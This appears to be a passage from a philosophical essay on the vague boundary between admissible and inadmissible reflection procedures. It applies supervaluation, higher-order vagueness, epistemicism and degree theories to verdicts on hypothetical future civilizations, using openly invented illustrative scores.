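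The plural civilization is close to what *Beyond Existential Risk* calls common-sense utopia. A hundred billion very happy people live there at any one time. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, they can choose among many cultures, and bargaining has replaced war.

All the scores below are invented. A score of 0 means that the future is exactly as good as an empty universe.

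| Future | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable workers | −8 | −9 | −6 | −7 | −5 | determinately bad |
| Mindless economy | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −1 | determinately not good; indeterminate whether bad |
| Happy descendants | 6 | 7 | −2 | 3 | 1 | indeterminate |
| Incomprehensible pursuits | 9 | −1 | −3 | 5 | −2 | indeterminate |
| Plural civilization | 5 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | determinately good |

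Scores in different columns are not comparable. The happy descendants score 7 under P2, but that doesn't mean she would care about them more after P2 than she would care after P1 about a future she scored 6. If we multiplied every score under P3 by 100, the happy descendants' total would fall from 15 to −183, but every entry in the last column would stay the same. The rule uses only the sign of each score and the ranking of futures within each column.

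The mindless economy is not determinately bad, because "bad" here means worse than an empty universe. After P1, P2 and P4, the woman regards machinery with nobody inside it as no better or worse than rock. After P3 and P5, she finds something grotesque in it. Many people would still regard the mindless economy as one of the worst things that could happen to us. If "bad" meant "worse than what we could have had instead", it would be determinately bad whenever the plural civilization was available, since it scores lower in every column.

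Comparisons like this do not depend on where we put zero. The value of the happy descendants is indeterminate, but they are determinately better than the mindless economy because they score higher after each of the five procedures. Even after P3, where she dislikes both, she would rather have joy without friendship than no joy at all. The incomprehensible civilization is not determinately better than the mindless economy, since it scores lower after P2 and P5. All the other futures are determinately better than the miserable workers.

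The plural civilization is determinately good, but it isn't determinately better than the happy descendants or the incomprehensible pursuits, whose values are both indeterminate. P1 and P2 rank the happy descendants above it, and P1 also ranks the incomprehensible pursuits above it. A determinately good future can therefore rank below an indeterminate one on some procedures, and someone who always chose the determinately good option would be adding a rule of her own.

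The incomprehensible pursuits come out best after P1, the happy descendants after P2, and the plural civilization after the other three procedures. So it is determinately true that one of the five futures is best, but no particular future is determinately the best. The first claim might lead someone to keep looking for the best future, but in this example no further fact settles which one it is.

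A determinately good future may also be far from the best one. MacAskill suggests that the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia might be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures. In the table, the plural civilization achieves 5/9 of the highest score after P1, 4/7 after P2 and all of it after the others. If these five futures were the only feasible ones, it would be determinately "mostly great" by MacAskill's 50% threshold, but not determinately near-best. Adding one stranger future that scored much higher after any one of the procedures could push it below 50%.

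Common sense seems to resist this. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, ordinary intuitions favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over any gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But for someone who maximizes expected value, that preference implies only that nothing is more than 1,000 times as good as the utopia, so the utopia could still achieve only 0.1% of what is possible.

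### A thousand generations of drift

A drifted civilization would probably not appear all at once. Suppose the plural civilization is generation 0, and its descendants' values drift a little in each of the next 1,000 generations. Suppose also that every procedure leads to "good" for the early generations and that, once its verdict has changed to "not good", it never changes back. The first generation that is not good is number 300 after P1, 420 after P2, 180 after P3, 500 after P4 and 260 after P5. (These numbers are invented too.) The rule then gives three stretches:

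- Generations 0 to 179 are determinately good.
- Generations 180 to 499 are indeterminate.
- Generations from 500 on are determinately not good.

As with the first bald man in the line, it is determinately true that some generation is the first that is not good, although no generation is determinately the first. All five procedures place that generation between 180 and 500, inclusive. Even with perfect records and the results of all five procedures, nobody could tell the people of generation 600 which parents had let things go wrong.

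No procedure puts the turn at generation 350, so it is determinately false that generation 350 is the first that isn't good, even though it is indeterminate whether generation 350 is good. This strange result comes from having only five procedures. A realistic set would contain many more, and their turning points might fill most of the gaps.

The drift could happen much faster than estimated here. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, Hanson assumes that cultures change at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At 25 years per generation and the old pace of change, the determinately good stretch would last 4,500 years. At fifty times that pace, the same drift would take 90 years, and some people born at the start might live to see the end. Hanson concludes that even without AI, our descendants'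 values would soon be very different from ours. His conclusion depends on values changing as fast as technology does, and change in values is much harder to measure than economic growth.

Stopping the drift while everything is still determinately good is not determinately better than letting it continue for a while. It would mean acting by generation 179, and after P4 the woman would say this was 320 generations earlier than necessary. If she also accepted Hanson's fears about rot, she might prefer generation 499 to a stagnant copy of generation 179. Values might also wander instead of moving steadily away. A civilization might lose friendship for fifty generations and then rediscover it, and a procedure could lead to "not good" for those fifty and "good" for the ones that follow.

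### Whose values are the starting point?

All these verdicts are relative to one woman alive today. Hanson thinks people today are too quick to side with their own generation. In his magazine essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he calls it a "huge evolutionary mistake" to fight our descendants because they are strange, since natural selection favours instincts for helping descendants who differ greatly from us. He counts AI systems among our descendants because, he argues, most human "genes", in his broad sense of whatever codes for our behaviour, are now in culture, and people are giving AI systems tendencies such as laughter, love, friendship, art and liberty, which those systems will tend to pass on when they help build better ones.

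If Hanson is right about this inheritance, many drifted civilizations would resemble the plural civilization more than the happy descendants who have no friends, and the woman's own procedures would rate them highly. This argument changes only the facts about the future, and her procedures remain the standard for judging it. His appeal to natural selection is weaker. Selection may favour people who side with their descendants, but this doesn't show that a person would side with them after reflection, and by Hanson's own account humans do not simply value having more descendants.

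Each of the woman's procedures starts from her values, but it can give great weight to whether the descendants are happy and get what they want. This is why the happy descendants score 7 after P2. A further proposal adds the descendants' values as a second starting point. A future is then determinately good only if every admissible procedure from either starting point leads to the verdict that it is good.

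Suppose the inhabitants of each populated future would approve of it after any admissible reflection. Counting their procedures as well as hers has these effects:

- The plural civilization is still determinately good.
- The happy descendants and the incomprehensible pursuits are still indeterminate, since her own procedures already disagree.
- The mindless economy keeps its verdict, because it contains nobody to reflect. (If unconscious programs can have values, and theirs favour the economy, it stops being determinately not good.)
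- The miserable workers are no longer determinately bad.

The last result is hard to accept. Selection might produce workers who hate every hour of their lives but still think, even after long reflection, that the output is worth it. Their approval would be enough to block the verdict that their future is bad. If they condemned their lives instead, that would not change the verdict, which already held without their views.

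The proposal works even worse for comparisons, because each future has its own judges. If the miserable workers would endorse their own world over the plural civilization, and both populations count, it is indeterminate whether the plural civilization is better. The same would happen whenever two populations each preferred their own future. A person choosing between futures would learn almost nothing from the rule, however terrible one of them was.

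If all the populations instead reflected together to reach a joint verdict, and numbers counted, future people would always outvote present people. About eight billion people are alive today, while common-sense utopia has a hundred billion at any one time, and a civilization that filled a galaxy could have vastly more. Who exists also depends on which future we choose, so a choice that creates more people of one kind also creates more votes for that choice.

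It seems better to keep a fixed starting point, treat the descendants' views as evidence, and give their regret far more weight than their approval. Regret might be more common than Hanson's picture suggests. If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right that evolved agents keep many conflicting values, the descendants' reflection procedures may disagree, and the value of their civilization could be indeterminate even by those procedures.

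Letting the starting point move also has a drawback. Suppose each generation's procedures place the first not-good generation between 180 and 500 generations ahead of it, as generation 0's do. Generation 550 is then determinately not good relative to generation 0, indeterminate relative to generation 100, and determinately good relative to generation 400. If every generation judged only the next hundred generations, it would judge them all determinately good, and the civilization could still drift anywhere.

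This doesn't prove that people alive in this century are the right starting point. The woman could equally be a Greek of Aristotle's time, and under the same rule our own civilization might be indeterminate, or worse, relative to her. Anyone who starts from present-day values has to say why, and the best reason may be that she is the one deciding what to do. Her descendants will have the same reason to start from their own values when they make decisions.

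### Does the rule say too little?

We don't need a theory to know that a galaxy of misery is bad or that a free, varied and happy civilization is good. Hanson and his critics disagree about the futures in between, and the rule leaves several of those indeterminate. A critic can fairly complain that the rule gives definite verdicts only where everyone already agreed.

The obvious reply is that this is the right result. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky on why goals are less constrained than beliefs. If someone has a false belief about the world, "reality hits back" and her predictions fail. Nothing comparable happens to someone who, after careful reflection, values the happy descendants or finds them sad. On this view, if nothing about the woman's starting point favours one of her procedures, her values are too imprecise to give a definite verdict, and the critic could get one only by choosing a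 procedure arbitrarily.

The reply works only if nothing favours one procedure over the others. A realist who thinks "good" is perfectly precise will deny this, and so will an idealizing subjectivist who thinks one way of reflecting, perhaps the long debate in P4, represents a person better than the rest.

Even people who accept the reply should be careful about when they use it. The numbers in the table make the happy descendants indeterminate, but we can't call the value of a real drifted civilization indeterminate simply because thoughtful people disagree about it today.

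A good part of the dispute may also be factual. Hanson expects future minds to feel joy and inherited friendship, while Yudkowsky and Soares, as Hanson reads them, expect minds that feel neither. They may disagree mostly about which row of the table the future will be in. Better theories of consciousness and evolution could narrow that disagreement, and the rule could then give a clear verdict on the future they were arguing about.

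The rule also gives more guidance on choices than on single futures. Someone deciding today would face probabilities, and a gamble can be determinately good or bad even when the value of one of its outcomes is indeterminate. If the woman is willing to multiply scores by probabilities, a coin toss between the happy descendants and the miserable workers is worth −1, −1, −4, −2 and −2 after the five procedures. All five values are negative, so the gamble is determinately bad, and she can turn it down without settling whether joy without friendship is good.

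Similarly, suppose a policy leads to the miserable workers with probability *p* and otherwise to the plural civilization. The policy is determinately good if *p* is below 4/13 (about 31%) and determinately bad if *p* is above 7/12 (about 58%). In between, its value is indeterminate. The procedures agree that the first future is bad and the second is good, but they differ over how bad the misery is relative to how good the plural civilization is. They therefore disagree about whether the chance of a good future is worth the risk.

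The critic's worry is more serious for the verdicts that looked safe. Common-sense utopia still contains a little suffering. If one of the woman's admissible procedures led her to strict negative utilitarianism, she would prefer an empty universe to a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, a few of whom sometimes have toothache, and the plural civilization would no longer be determinately good. Most people would want to exclude that procedure, but it may involve no factual mistake, brainwashing or blow to the head, and the rule does not allow them to exclude a procedure because they dislike its conclusion.

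## 1975 to 2026: When it is indeterminate which procedures are admissible

Excluding a reflection procedure requires a reason other than disliking its conclusions. The obvious person to ask is the one whose values are in question. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith finds that neither asking her as she is now nor asking her as she would be after reflecting works well.

### Asking the person herself

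Suppose we ask the woman today which procedures she trusts. She respects careful argument, but she also feels nobody should be able to argue her out of her friendships, so she can't decide whether to trust P3, the procedure that guards her attachment to friendship and art. Reflection was supposed to resolve conflicts like this one, but she has to resolve it before she can reflect. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that disagrees about voting procedures to vote on them using the best procedure.

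Clear preferences about reflection would not remove the difficulty. In one of his examples, Harriet wants her co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't. Most people would side with her wish, but both are desires, and a subjectivist has to explain why a desire about desires should outrank the others. Preferences about reflection can also be foolish. Some people would choose to settle their beliefs early and never learn anything that might disturb them. If a person's current choice determines what counts as legitimate reflection, those people cannot be making a mistake.

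It would be circular to pick out the admissible procedures by asking which ones she would trust after reflecting, because we would first have to decide how she should reflect. Most procedures would also recommend themselves. She would be glad to have protected her friendships after P3, or to have climbed into the bliss machines after years inside them. A victim of brainwashing can be just as grateful, so self-endorsement does not separate admissible procedures from inadmissible ones.

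### Three tests

If the person can't settle the matter, a general test might. Carlsmith discusses several, and each handles some cases well.

One test is full information, on which a procedure is admissible only if it leaves the person knowing all the relevant facts. Carlsmith finds it the most compelling candidate, partly because someone who knows everything has nothing more to learn from the world before she decides. It deals easily with the petrol in the glass. But suppose a novel with no falsehoods or logical errors regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She can know every fact about the novel, including its effect on readers, without reading it, so the test doesn't settle whether she should read it. She might well call the book brainwashing beforehand, though she would say afterwards that it had opened her eyes.

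Full information also requires changing the person enormously. Carlsmith asks what an ant would value if it knew everything. We could perhaps build a vast mind out of an ant, but it would be strange to ask that mind what the ant really wants. He then asks what, if anything, makes humans different.

Another test requires reflection to proceed in small steps, each endorsed by the self who takes it. A self can endorse a step by mistake, so somebody should check. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and never take a step of reasoning that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. Any stopping place seems arbitrary, though, and Carlsmith himself asks why there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or a further set of copies to check the second ten.

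Small steps also face a version of the paradox of baldness. Suppose the altruist reads one sentence of the novel each week and approves of each tiny change in herself. She ends up an egoist who would horrify her original self, although her views never changed much from one week to the next. Requiring her original self to endorse every step as well would prevent this, but it would also rule out anything she could appreciate only after changing.

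The remaining test, which Carlsmith credits to a discussion with Carl Shulman, counts against a method of persuasion if it would have worked whatever its content. This excludes an orator who can convince anybody of anything, or a pattern of pixels with the same power. But it also casts doubt on a person's love for her home town, since she would have come to love a different town if she had grown up there. And it doesn't exclude the novel, which works because of what it contains. People usually distrust such persuasion because it doesn't track the truth, but an idealizing subjectivist can't give that reason, because she doesn't think there is an independent truth about value to track.

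A procedure could pass all three tests and still be doubtful. In one such procedure, P6, the woman learns all the relevant facts and also relives, as vividly as she can, the worst hours of everyone who has ever suffered. She comes out believing that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering, though she still thinks that a happy world is good if nobody in it suffers. She approved of each further memory, and the memories changed her because of what was in them. Firth's ideal observer, who can vividly imagine everything that everyone goes through, would have to do something similar. A critic could reply that P6 is lopsided, since she never relives anyone's happiest hours, or that it simply traumatizes her. A different complaint about P3 is that someone who decides in advance which convictions to protect is hardly reflecting.

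### What changes when the boundary moves

The verdicts on the woman's five futures assumed that P1 to P5 were exactly the admissible procedures. A stricter standard might exclude P3, and a looser one might admit P6. Suppose that after P6 she would score the miserable workers −10, the mindless economy 0, the happy descendants −3 and the incomprehensible pursuits −4. She would score the plural civilization −1, because a few of its people still have toothache.

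| Future | Strict: no P3 | Original: P1 to P5 | Generous: P1 to P6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable workers | determinately bad | determinately bad | determinately bad |
| Mindless economy | determinately not good | determinately not good | determinately not good |
| Happy descendants | determinately good | indeterminate | indeterminate |
| Incomprehensible pursuits | indeterminate | indeterminate | indeterminate |
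| Plural civilization | determinately good | determinately good | indeterminate |
| Determinately good generations of drift | 0 to 259 | 0 to 179 | 0 to 89 |

P3 was the only procedure that counted against the happy descendants, who have lost art and friendship. Without it, their future is determinately good, and the thousand-generation drift remains determinately good until generation 259.

The generous column depends on the extra assumption that the early generations of the drift have abolished pain and that it returns in generation 90. The drift began with the plural civilization as generation 0. If people in that generation already have toothache, P6 leads to "not good" from the start, and no generation is determinately good.

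Two verdicts on single futures hold under every change. The miserable workers' future is bad, and the mindless economy is not good. The miserable workers' future also remains determinately worse than each of the others. Other comparisons are less secure. The happy descendants were determinately better than the mindless economy, but P6 reverses that ranking.

### "Determinately" more than once

If nothing settles which column is right, then nothing settles whether the plural civilization is determinately good. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. For example, some men are borderline cases of "bald", and there also seems to be no sharp line between them and the men who are clearly bald.

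The simplest form of supervaluation can't represent indeterminacy about which procedures are admissible. As Varzi explains, Fine's 1975 paper counts a sentence as determinately true if it is true at the base point, before anyone has made the language more precise, which amounts to being supertrue. What is determinate is therefore the same on every precisification, so whether a sentence is determinately true is itself always determinate. On this treatment, the woman's verdicts can't reflect her doubts about P3 and P6.

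Timothy Williamson's 1994 book *Vagueness* explains what has to change. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* reports his recommendation that supervaluationists make admissibility relative, so that a point can count a second point as admissible, and the second can count a third, without the first counting the third. The semantics then has two rules:

- Each point sees a set of points, which always includes itself.
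- "Determinately X" is true at a point if and only if X is true at every point that it sees.

Suppose the possible cut-offs for "tall" are the whole centimetres from 175 to 185. Relative to each cut-off, only that cut-off and its immediate neighbours are admissible, because one centimetre seems too little to separate a reasonable cut-off from an absurd one. A man who is 181 cm is determinately tall relative to the 180 cut-off, because he is tall by the 179, 180 and 181 cut-offs. Relative to 181, he is tall but not determinately tall, because 182 is admissible and he is too short for it. Since 181 is admissible relative to 180, he is not determinately determinately tall relative to 180.

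Each further "determinately" raises the required height by a centimetre. At the 180 cm cut-off, a man needs to be 182 cm to be determinately determinately tall and 183 cm for a third "determinately".

Reflection procedures can work in the same way if each one comes with its own standard of legitimate reflection. Today the woman might accept P4, the long debate among her copies. After the debate, she might accept P6, which she would refuse today. P4 would then correspond to the middle cut-off, and a future that she counts as determinately good today might not be determinately determinately good.

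In *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), Rosanna Keefe defends supervaluation by saying that "admissible" is itself vague, so we should supervaluate over it too. Suppose there are many versions of P6, each with one more hour of other people's suffering than the last. If the version with one hour is admissible and the version with a million hours is not, then on every way of making "admissible" precise there is a longest admissible version, but no version is determinately the longest admissible one.

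Under her method, it is indeterminate whether the plural civilization is determinately good, because that claim is true in two columns of the table and false in the third. The claim that the miserable workers' future is determinately bad is true in all three, so that future is determinately determinately bad. A verdict that is determinate in every column holds after every procedure that any column admits. Adding a level therefore has the same effect as pooling all the procedures. It can remove determinate verdicts but never create them.

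*Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy* begins from Quine's view that nothing determines a single correct assignment of meanings to a language. Several assignments are equally acceptable, and each makes every sentence either true or false, though a sentence can be true under one and false under another. The choice between columns could be similar. Each column would give a complete answer about what is determinate, and the only indeterminacy would be in which column to use.

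### Does anything survive every level?

A sentence is absolutely determinate if it stays true however many times we put "determinately" in front of it. As we add levels without end, the determinate verdicts might all disappear, or some might remain at every level.

In the height example, "absolutely tall" still has a sharp boundary. No cut-off is above 185 cm, so a man of 185 cm is absolutely tall, but a man of 184 cm is not, because a chain of neighbouring cut-offs leads up to 185 cm. Williamson argued that the problem is general. If a sentence is absolutely determinate at some point, it is true at every point that any chain of steps can reach from there. Every point reachable from the next point in a chain is also reachable from the first, so the sentence is absolutely determinate at the next point too. If steps can be taken in both directions, as they can between neighbouring cut-offs,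 a sentence that is not absolutely determinate at one point is not absolutely determinate at the next either, so there are no borderline cases of absolute determinacy.

Keefe, taking up a suggestion of Williamson's, answers that we can describe the vagueness of "absolutely" only in a richer language with a new word for "determinately", and that this language will be vague too, and so on forever. *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* objects that the claim "all of these languages are vague" doesn't seem to belong to any of them. Keefe can reply that nobody will ever be able to point to one that is precise.

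For reflection, the size of the remainder depends on how far the chains go. We could line up procedures from a friendly conversation to a forced brain rewiring, each slightly more coercive than the last. If each procedure's standard admitted the next, the chain would reach the rewiring, which could make the woman want as much suffering as possible. Then even the miserable workers' future would not be absolutely bad, and no verdict about any future would be safe.

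A stable remainder requires the chains to stay within a bound. They might end at an outermost procedure, as the cut-offs end at 185, or go on forever in shrinking steps. If the 180 cm cut-off admitted cut-offs only up to 181, the 181 cut-off only up to 181.5, the 181.5 cut-off only up to 181.75, and so on, the chain would never reach 182. Someone 182 cm tall would then be absolutely tall and someone 181.9 cm tall would not, so there would still be a sharp edge. Within this semantics, anyone who wants some verdicts to hold at every level has to accept that some verdicts only just do.

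Delia Graff Fara reached a similar conclusion in 2003 by a different route. Supervaluationists want to say that no determinately good generation comes directly before one that is determinately not good. Fara called claims of this kind gap principles, and vagueness at every level seems to require one for each level. Write G*n* for "generation *n* is good", D for "determinately" and ¬ for "not". The first three are:

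1. If DG*n*, then ¬D¬G(*n*+1).
2. If DDG*n*, then ¬D¬DG(*n*+1).
3. If DDDG*n*, then ¬D¬DDG(*n*+1).

Suppose there are only four generations, where the first is good and the fourth is not. If we may always infer DX from X, the fourth is determinately not good. Principle 1 then implies ¬DG3, so D¬DG3. Principle 2 implies ¬DDG2, so D¬DDG2. Principle 3 implies ¬DDDG1. But the first generation is good, so we can also infer DDDG1, a contradiction. A drift of a thousand steps needs a thousand gap principles, but the argument is the same.

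Varzi's point-by-point definition of validity blocks the inference from X to DX ("determinately X"). But the contradiction returns if the goodness of the first generation, the badness of the last and the gap principles are all determinate through enough levels. So a finite drift with absolutely clear ends must have a sharp boundary at some level.

Counting categories, as *Supervaluationism, Dynamic Supervaluationism, and Higher-Order Vagueness* does, also shows the difficulty. The first level of vagueness needs three categories: determinately good, indeterminate and determinately not good. The second needs five, the third nine, and the *n*th level 2*ⁿ* + 1. By the tenth level there are 1,025 categories, but the drift from generation 0 to generation 1,000 has 1,001 generations. A supervaluationist could answer that some categories may be empty in a particular history, as long as possible generations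 would fill them.

Fine himself came to think that supervaluation merely moves the sharp line. He argued in 2008 that people who avoid a sharp line between the bald and the not bald end up with one between the definitely bald and the rest, or at some higher level. In a later paper, he added that any special status we give the men in the middle will have its own borderline cases.

Fine concludes that we should stop explaining vagueness through single cases. If someone answers yes or no to "Is this man bald?" for every man in the line, Fine denies the complete list of answers, even if it switches only once from yes to no. In the drift, if generation 0 is good and generation 1,000 is not, there are 1,000 single-switch lists, and he would reject them all. His account would badly undermine the agreement rule, because the rule labels particular futures indeterminate and he doesn't allow a single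 case to be indeterminate, except perhaps in some other sense.

### The same dispute about probabilities

Writers on probability face the same question. *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness* (Rinard 2017) uses the example of your confidence that you will find a four-leaf clover tomorrow. No exact number seems to capture it, so some theorists represent your beliefs with a set of probability functions, and count something as determinate if it is true on every function in the set. But the probabilities that the set gives to finding a clover have an exact upper limit, and a limit of 0.0001 seems as arbitrary as one of 0.00009.

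Rinard finds that adding an endless series of levels still leaves a sharp line around the absolutely clear cases. Replacing the levels with degrees of truth leaves a line between what is completely true and what is slightly less than completely true. She argues that the only way out is to deny that we can sort every case into those that are as true as possible and those that are not. On her view, we can't even sort them into those we can classify and those we can't, because that would bring the line back. Some cases are still clear. For example, you are definitely more confident that a coin with a 70% bias towards heads will land heads than that you will find the clover.

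If she is right, the woman can still say that the miserable workers' future is determinately bad. But she would have to give up the idea that every future falls into one of the agreement rule's categories.

*Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* suggests that using sets is part of the problem. Instead of representing beliefs with a set, it treats the word "credence" as vague and supervaluates over it, and it claims that this can accommodate higher-order vagueness in a way that a set cannot. It compares a degree of belief to a resting heart rate, which you have even while you are running, though your heart would beat differently if you rested by lying down in a cool room than if you rested by sitting up in a warm one. "What she would value after ideal reflection" looks rather like a resting heart rate. The agreement rule, as stated so far, uses a set A(*s*), which has definite members. Treating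 "admissible" as a vague word without assuming that such a set exists would be closer to the paper's approach.

The dispute resurfaced when EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), held from 17 to 23 August, invited responses to a series of posts by Anthony DiGiovanni, who argues that altruists often cannot say which of their options is better overall. His argument uses a set of probability functions and the maximality rule, which ranks one option above another only if the first does better on every function in the set. This rule has the same structure as the agreement rule.

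Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, announced the winners of the accompanying essay competition on 29 August. In an essay that tied for second place, Magnus Vinding objected that under maximality a single dissenting function can abruptly turn a determinate preference into an indeterminate one. He proposed that preferences should come in degrees. Two judges were not persuaded. Jesse Clifton thinks the boundaries of the set are "hopelessly fuzzy" in practice, so we couldn't say whether one option is determinately better even to some degree. Andreas Mogensen noted that maximality is meant to answer whether one option should be preferred to another, which on its face is a yes-or-no question.

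Vinding's objection is strong where a function of doubtful admissibility decides the result, and P6 is a similar case. Clifton's reply suggests that the fuzziness is bad enough to cause problems for graded rules as well, but it doesn't defend a sharp boundary.

### Living with a vague boundary

One response is that a vague boundary is harmless. Dominic Hyde, for example, thinks "vague" is itself vague but that this causes no problems. People can use "bald" without knowing where its borderline cases begin, and the woman can condemn the miserable workers' future without deciding about P6.

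This is reasonable for verdicts that every plausible standard supports, but the comparison with baldness understates how much the boundary matters. Moving the cut-off for "bald" by one hair reclassifies very few people. Because the agreement rule requires unanimity, moving one procedure across the boundary can change the verdict on an entire civilization. The plural civilization is good after five procedures and only slightly bad after P6, yet its verdict depends on whether P6 counts.

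Perhaps admissibility comes in degrees. P4 might be fully legitimate, P3 mostly so and P6 only slightly, in which case P6's dissent should presumably matter less. People already talk about persuasion this way, and consider a pushy friend less objectionable than a cult. But there would still be a sharp line between full admissibility and slightly less, so Rinard's objection would still apply, and somebody would have to assign the degrees. Legitimacy may also have no scale. P3 and P6 have such different faults that neither may be more legitimate than the other, and giving each a number would hide that.

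Carlsmith prefers to say that the boundary is partly up to us. He thinks a person can decide how much authority to give each of her possible idealized selves. One of his friends was distressed that his own idealized self might resemble Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self, even if every idealization procedure leads to it. The logician Hao-Cheng Fu similarly proposes that speakers who use a vague word are working with a well-defined set of precisifications. On this approach, the woman could declare that P6 doesn't count, and the plural civilization would be determinately good relative to her decision.

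A choice like this removes the indeterminacy, but someone else with the same starting values could choose differently without either of them being mistaken. It also reopens the question of whether she may exclude a procedure because of where it leads. Carlsmith thinks people sensibly do this. If a method of reflection would make you abandon something you cherish, you can treat that as a reason to doubt the method.

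But if the woman excludes every procedure that rates a future she already likes as bad, all her favourite futures will be determinately good, and the rule will only repeat her present values. She could guard against this by deciding which procedures to admit before she learns their results, but then she couldn't reject a procedure when its conclusion is the best evidence that something went wrong.

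## Other ways to treat disagreement among procedures, and what each advises

Suppose the woman has settled on P1 to P5 as her admissible procedures. She would call the happy descendants good after following any of them except P3. The agreement rule makes their value indeterminate, but she could instead think that one procedure is right and that she can't tell which, count the procedures on each side, or average the scores. The table shows the result of each approach when every procedure has the same weight.

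| Future | Agreement rule | One unknown right procedure | Share of procedures that lead to "good" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miserable workers | determinately bad | known to be bad | 0 | −7 |
| Mindless economy | determinately not good | known not to be good | 0 | −1 |
| Happy descendants | indeterminate | unknown | 0.8 | 3 |
| Incomprehensible pursuits | indeterminate | unknown | 0.4 | 1.6 |
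| Plural civilization | determinately good | known to be good | 1 | 6 |

### One right procedure that nobody can identify

Williamson's book *Vagueness* explains why we can't locate the sharp boundaries that epistemicists think vague words have. Where the boundary of "blue" falls depends on how a whole community uses the word, and slight differences in usage would move it. Someone who guesses that patch 545 in a row of colour patches is the last blue one may be right, but she could so easily have been wrong that her guess isn't knowledge.

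On this view, exactly one reflection procedure correctly idealizes the woman's values, and she cannot find out which. Whatever is indeterminate under the agreement rule is instead unknown. The other verdicts stay the same, because all five procedures lead to them. The view's main attraction is its simplicity, since she needs no special logic and can think about the happy descendants as she thinks about anything else she is unsure of.

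Epistemicism also offers a simple account of hard comparisons. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, Williams borrows an example from Miriam Schoenfield in which you could give a bag of goods to an arts charity or a homeless charity. Neither option seems better and, as with Broome's churches, they don't seem equal either, because adding a penny to one doesn't make it seem better. Many philosophers conclude that the two are incomparable. In 2018 Flanigan and Halstead replied on the epistemicist's behalf that one charity may be better by more than a penny's worth, even if we can't tell.

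Williams reports a difficulty from Ruth Chang, who thinks that someone torn between the charities may give to either. On the standard model of uncertainty, both choices are permitted only if their expected values are exactly equal, and then the extra penny would make one of them compulsory. An epistemicist could answer that only one choice is permitted and that nobody can be blamed for making the other. This answer seems a little harsh on the donor, but not absurd.

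The more serious problem is explaining what makes one procedure correct. A realist can appeal to the facts about value, but an idealizing subjectivist has no such facts to appeal to. If she borrows Williamson's answer, whether a galaxy of happy descendants is good could depend on small accidents in how people use words like "good".

Williams doubts that moral words work like this, citing a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. On Earth, the use of "permissible" follows some property to do with consequences. On Twin Earth it follows Kant's categorical imperative, but the word plays the same part in praise, blame and decisions. A visitor from Earth would think the locals were wrong about what is permissible, not that they were talking about something else. If so, the word keeps its reference through very large changes in usage, whereas Williamson's explanation requires tiny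 changes in usage to move the boundary. The boundary could still shift slightly, but Williams thinks the visitor would react the same way if the two planets disagreed only about borderline cases.

This objection targets Williamson's explanation of our ignorance, so an epistemicist who explains it differently could avoid the objection. Williams sees more promise in a theory he developed with Elizabeth Barnes, which Barnes and Ross Cameron applied to the future. On this theory, the world itself leaves some matters unsettled, but we should still be uncertain about them in the ordinary way.

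### Counting procedures

Williams (2010), in *Degree supervaluational logic*, develops a version of supervaluation in which determinacy comes in degrees. A sentence's degree of truth is the share of precisifications on which it is true. If we count reflection procedures instead of precisifications, "the happy descendants are good" is true to degree 0.8 and "the incomprehensible pursuits are good" is true to degree 0.4.

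The strongest argument for degrees is that admitting one doubtful procedure makes only a small difference, which seems right. Under supervaluation, admitting P6, the procedure in which the woman relives everyone's worst hours, took the plural civilization from determinately good to indeterminate. Under the degree view, the plural civilization only drops from 1 to 5/6, and the happy descendants drop from 0.8 to 2/3.

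But the degree depends on how we count procedures. P3 protects the woman's attachment to friendship and art, and there might be ten versions of it that protect slightly different sets of convictions. If we list all ten and each leads to the same verdict as P3, the happy descendants are good to degree 4/14, or about 0.29, although nothing about them or her has changed.

Weights that didn't depend on how finely we divide the procedures would fix this, but it's unclear what to base them on. The probability that she would follow each procedure is a poor basis, since she might well join a cult, and legitimacy may have no scale that could supply weights. Weights based on how far she trusts each procedure today would leave the decision to the conflicted person whom reflection was supposed to help. Giving equal weight to each family of similar procedures leaves open what counts as a family. The agreement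 rule needs no weights, and listing ten versions of P3 instead of one would not change its verdicts as long as all ten led to the same verdicts.

Degrees also give odd results when claims are combined. "The happy descendants are good" is true to degree 0.8, since it fails only after P3. "The plural civilization is better than the incomprehensible pursuits" is also true to degree 0.8, since it fails only after P1. Both claims hold after the other three procedures, so their conjunction is true to degree 0.6. If the woman accepts whatever is true to at least degree 0.75, she accepts each claim but can't accept their conjunction.

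Williams suggests that a believer in degrees should take the option that is permissible to the highest degree. He tests the idea on a promise to bring something blue to a bower bird, which collects blue things. You should bring a blue spoon rather than a greenish-blue fork, but that fork rather than a red knife. The degree theory easily gets both cases right, while theories that treat borderline claims as neither true nor false, or as both, have trouble doing so. Among the woman's five futures, the plural civilization is best after three procedures, and the happy descendants and the incomprehensible pursuits are each best after one, so by this rule she should choose the plural civilization.

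This rule doesn't take into account how much is at stake. Suppose she had only two options, the plural civilization and another future that she would rank just above it after P1, P2 and P4, but below the miserable workers after P3 and P5. The other future is better to degree 0.6, so under the rule she should choose it. Williams notes in passing that the matching rule for ordinary uncertainty, doing whatever is most likely to be right, is known to fail for this kind of reason.

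### Averaging the scores

She can take the stakes into account by treating the disagreement as moral uncertainty. She assigns each procedure a probability of being right, multiplies its score for a future by that probability, and adds up the results. The last column of the table shows the totals when the probabilities are equal. The plural civilization wins clearly, and the future that two procedures would lead her to rank below the miserable workers will probably lose.

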